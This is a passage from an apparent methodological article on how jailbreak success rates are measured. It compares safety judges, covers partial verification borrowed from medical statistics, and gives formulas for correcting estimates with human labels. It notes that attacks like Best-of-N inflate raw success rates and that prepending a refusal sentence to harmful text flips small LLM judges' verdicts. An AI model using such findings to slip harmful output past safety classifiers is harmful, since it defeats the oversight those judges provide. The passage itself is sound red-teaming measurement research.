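The researchers tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful. Accuracy averaged 57% across the requests, compared with 50% for guessing. On a balanced set, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so 57% corresponds to a J of 0.14. Changing the threshold would have helped little, at least for JailJudge. On one target's outputs, the chance that it scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Agreement between judges was not a sign of accuracy either, since for some requests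 they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong.

Human ratings of harmfulness stayed flat as the attacks went through more rounds of optimisation. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of each prompt, had the highest raw success rate but the lowest after correction.

### What the audit could not measure

People labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the audit can estimate StrongREJECT's precision on the outputs it collected, but not its sensitivity. In the 100-output example, labelling only the 24 flagged outputs would reveal 16 harmful and 8 harmless. The judge would seem to have flagged every harmful output and every harmless one, so its J would appear to be 0 instead of 0.70.

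Medical researchers call this *partial verification*. For example, doctors usually recommend a prostate biopsy only to men with a high result on the PSA blood test, so they learn little about cancers in men with low results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that verifying only positive results makes a test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, look too low. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review of 112 studies in major medical journals found this mistake in 54% of them.

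The other four judges had near-chance accuracy on a subset that was hard because the StrongREJECT screen had removed most of the obvious refusals. If StrongREJECT flagged 10% of all outputs, and another judge classified 57% of those outputs and 99% of the rest correctly, that judge would be about 95% accurate overall. But the hard subset matters a great deal in red teaming because it contains the outputs that studies report as successes.

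The lack of change in harmfulness is harder to interpret, because an attack can improve by turning refusals into harmful answers. That would increase the number of flagged outputs without making the average flagged output more harmful. According to an appendix to the audit, the screening probably explains why harmfulness was already fairly high at the start.

The reversed ranking depends on multiplying the raw success rate by the judge's precision. For single answers, the result is the share of outputs that are both flagged and harmful. It leaves out any harm that the judge missed, and StrongREJECT may have missed more harm from some attacks than from others. The correction can also be too severe for attacks that make many tries. At a precision of 22%, ten flagged answers with independent errors would include at least one harmful answer 92% of the time. For this reason, the audit recommends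 collecting several flagged answers per request. But errors on the same request tend to be correlated, so someone still has to read the answers.

The researchers also released a set of 41 requests on which the judges' average accuracy is 70%. Comparisons on this set are more reliable but narrower in scope, because it leaves out the requests whose answers are hardest to judge.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) still uses partial verification. A fast scorer selects candidate successes, and a panel of five language models from different companies rechecks them. A success counts only if at least four of the five agree. This should remove many false alarms, but the panel does not check harmful outputs that the fast scorer missed.

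### The same outputs under different judges

When two judges score the same outputs, any difference in the measured rate must come from the judges. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares GPT-4 with a keyword matcher on 100 outputs. Both missed 13.2% of the harmful outputs, but GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones, while the keyword matcher flagged 53.2%. These rates imply that human raters counted 38 successes, GPT-4 counted 36 and the keyword matcher counted 66.

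Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the HarmBench classifier with three small language models on 596 outputs, of which a majority of human raters had labelled about 45% harmful. The published precision and recall imply these values:

| Judge | Measured rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | J | Measured rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 44% |
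| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 3% |

Multiplying the attack success rate by precision works well for the classifier, which misses almost no harmful outputs. Gao (2026) acknowledges that it does not help with the two Qwen judges, which mainly err by missing harmful outputs. The comparison may favor the classifier, because the outputs come from the set that HarmBench's developers used to validate it. The language-model judges were small and used a single, untuned prompt, so larger ones might do much better.

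Style strongly affected the language-model judges. When Gao added a refusal sentence before harmful text, the judges reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct flags, while the classifier reversed 0.4%. With such a judge, a target that apologises before complying would look safer than one that complies without apologising.

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested the evaluators in garak, a vulnerability scanner. They used a language model as a judge to rescore about 23,000 answers from three target models, then compared its verdicts with those of garak's detectors, most of which look for fixed patterns. The two disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of those. Another model, acting as verifier, agreed with the judge 89% of the time and with the detectors 72% of the time. But the detectors did better than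 the judge in four of the 22 categories, so replacing all of them would be a mistake.

Erez and colleagues report that success rates can vary by up to ±33 percentage points depending on the evaluator. They base these ranges on how often the evaluator and the verifier disagree. This gives a worst case, since false alarms and missed successes partly cancel out in a success rate. The verifier is also fallible, matching 93% of 200 labels by the study's first author, with ten false positives and four false negatives.

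The choice of judge also matters more for some types of harm than for others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* had six language models rate the same answers. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 for verdicts on whether English answers about violence and similar topics were safe. For automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, it was −0.04, although pairs of judges gave the same verdict 74% of the time. Skewed labels can lower alpha, but the judges did disagree here, since one called most of the advice unsafe and the others did not. The study had no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was right.

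### Estimating the rate from flagged and passed outputs

A team can avoid both borrowed error rates and the division by J if people label outputs from the final attacks. The estimate is then:

true rate = (share flagged × harmful share of flagged) + (share passed × harmful share of passed)

For each combination of target and attack, the team should:

1. Decide before scoring whether a success means one harmful answer or any harmful answer in K tries.
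2. Draw random samples of the outputs that the judge flagged and of those that it passed.
3. Have raters label both samples by the written definition, without knowing the judge's verdict, the attack or the target.
4. Calculate the true rate from the formula, and an interval by resampling whole prompts.
5. Publish the counts, along with the judge's sensitivity, false positive rate and J.

Suppose a judge flags 30% of 5,000 outputs from different prompts. Raters find that 120 of 200 flagged outputs and 10 of 200 passed outputs are harmful. The estimated true rate is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 21.5%, with a 95% interval from about 18.5% to 24.5%. The raw rate is 30%, and multiplying it by the judge's precision gives 18%.

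If success means any harmful answer in K tries, raters can read the flagged answers to each request until they find a harmful one. A request then counts as a success only if a rater has seen a harmful answer to it. For requests without a confirmed success, raters should also read a sample of the unflagged answers to help estimate how many successes the judge missed.

When harm is rare, the passed outputs become the main source of uncertainty. If the judge flags 1% of outputs and raters find no harm in 200 passed ones, as many as 1.5% of the passed outputs could still be harmful, which is more than the judge flagged. Medical statisticians have the same problem, and Begg and Greenes devised a standard correction for partial verification, but *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* concludes that such methods fail when there are few false negatives.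 A red team can reduce the problem with stratified sampling, using a second judge to pick out suspicious passed outputs and labelling more of those.

Labeling every combination is expensive. Five attacks on four targets, with 400 labels per combination, require 8,000 labels. Pooling labels across combinations reduces that number, but is reasonable only if the judge's error rates are similar across them. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J between models with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the team should not pool, but the mathematics example shows that pooling can be unsafe even when the interval includes zero.

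When raters apply different standards, the team should calculate a separate rate for each. Suppose the figures above count harmful fiction as a success, and a second standard excludes it:

| Standard | Harmful, of 200 flagged | Harmful, of 200 passed | True rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful fiction counts | 120 | 10 | 21.5% | 18.5% to 24.5% |
| Harmful fiction does not count | 80 | 4 | 13.4% | 10.9% to 15.9% |

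Each interval reflects only sampling error, so neither accounts for the difference between the standards. An attack that relies on fiction may also rank first under one standard and last under the other, so readers need both rankings.

### When the reference standard makes mistakes

Human raters make mistakes even when they share a standard, so the measured-rate identity applies to them too. Suppose 5% of outputs are harmful, and a panel has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The panel will label 9.5% of outputs harmful, nearly twice the true share. Only half of those are truly harmful, so a perfect judge scored against the panel's labels would appear to have a sensitivity of 50%.

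Sending only the disagreements between judge and panel to a senior rater does not solve this. The senior rater's review can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so the judge's apparent accuracy can only rise. The senior rater should also see a random sample of the outputs on which the judge and the panel agreed.

Epidemiologists often have no definitive test either, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* addresses this situation. One approach is a *latent class model*, such as the Dawid–Skene models described earlier. It treats harmfulness as a hidden property and estimates its prevalence and each rater's error rates from how often each combination of verdicts occurs.

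Two raters can produce four combinations of verdicts. The shares of outputs in each combination add up to 100%, so only three are independent, which is too few to estimate two sensitivities, two false positive rates and the prevalence of harmful outputs. Three raters give seven independent shares for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate them but not to test the model's assumptions. Two raters can also be enough if they label two sets of outputs with different prevalence and have the same error rates on both. Outputs from before and after training would differ in prevalence, but the raters' error rates would probably differ too.

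Raters who share a standard can bias such a model, as they can a Dawid–Skene model. It may even estimate the prevalence of something other than harm. Suppose three judges score the trained generator's answers in the three-family example, each with the error rates given there and with errors that are independent within each family. A latent class model fitted to their verdicts would estimate that 86% of the answers are harmful, when 5% are. It would also estimate each judge's J at about 0.77. The hidden property that best explains the judges' agreement is whether an answer tends to be flagged, and most answers with that property come from the harmless family.

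Latent class models are therefore better suited to slips among independent human raters than to groups of similar language-model judges.

A simpler approach is to vary the panel's error rates over a plausible range, as Edwards and colleagues suggest for studies without validation data. If the panel's sensitivity is between 0.90 and 1 and its false positive rate is between 0 and 0.05, the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the estimate of 21.5% to a true rate between 17% and 24%, before allowing for sampling error. The team still has to justify the range, for example by having specialists check a random sample of the panel's labels.
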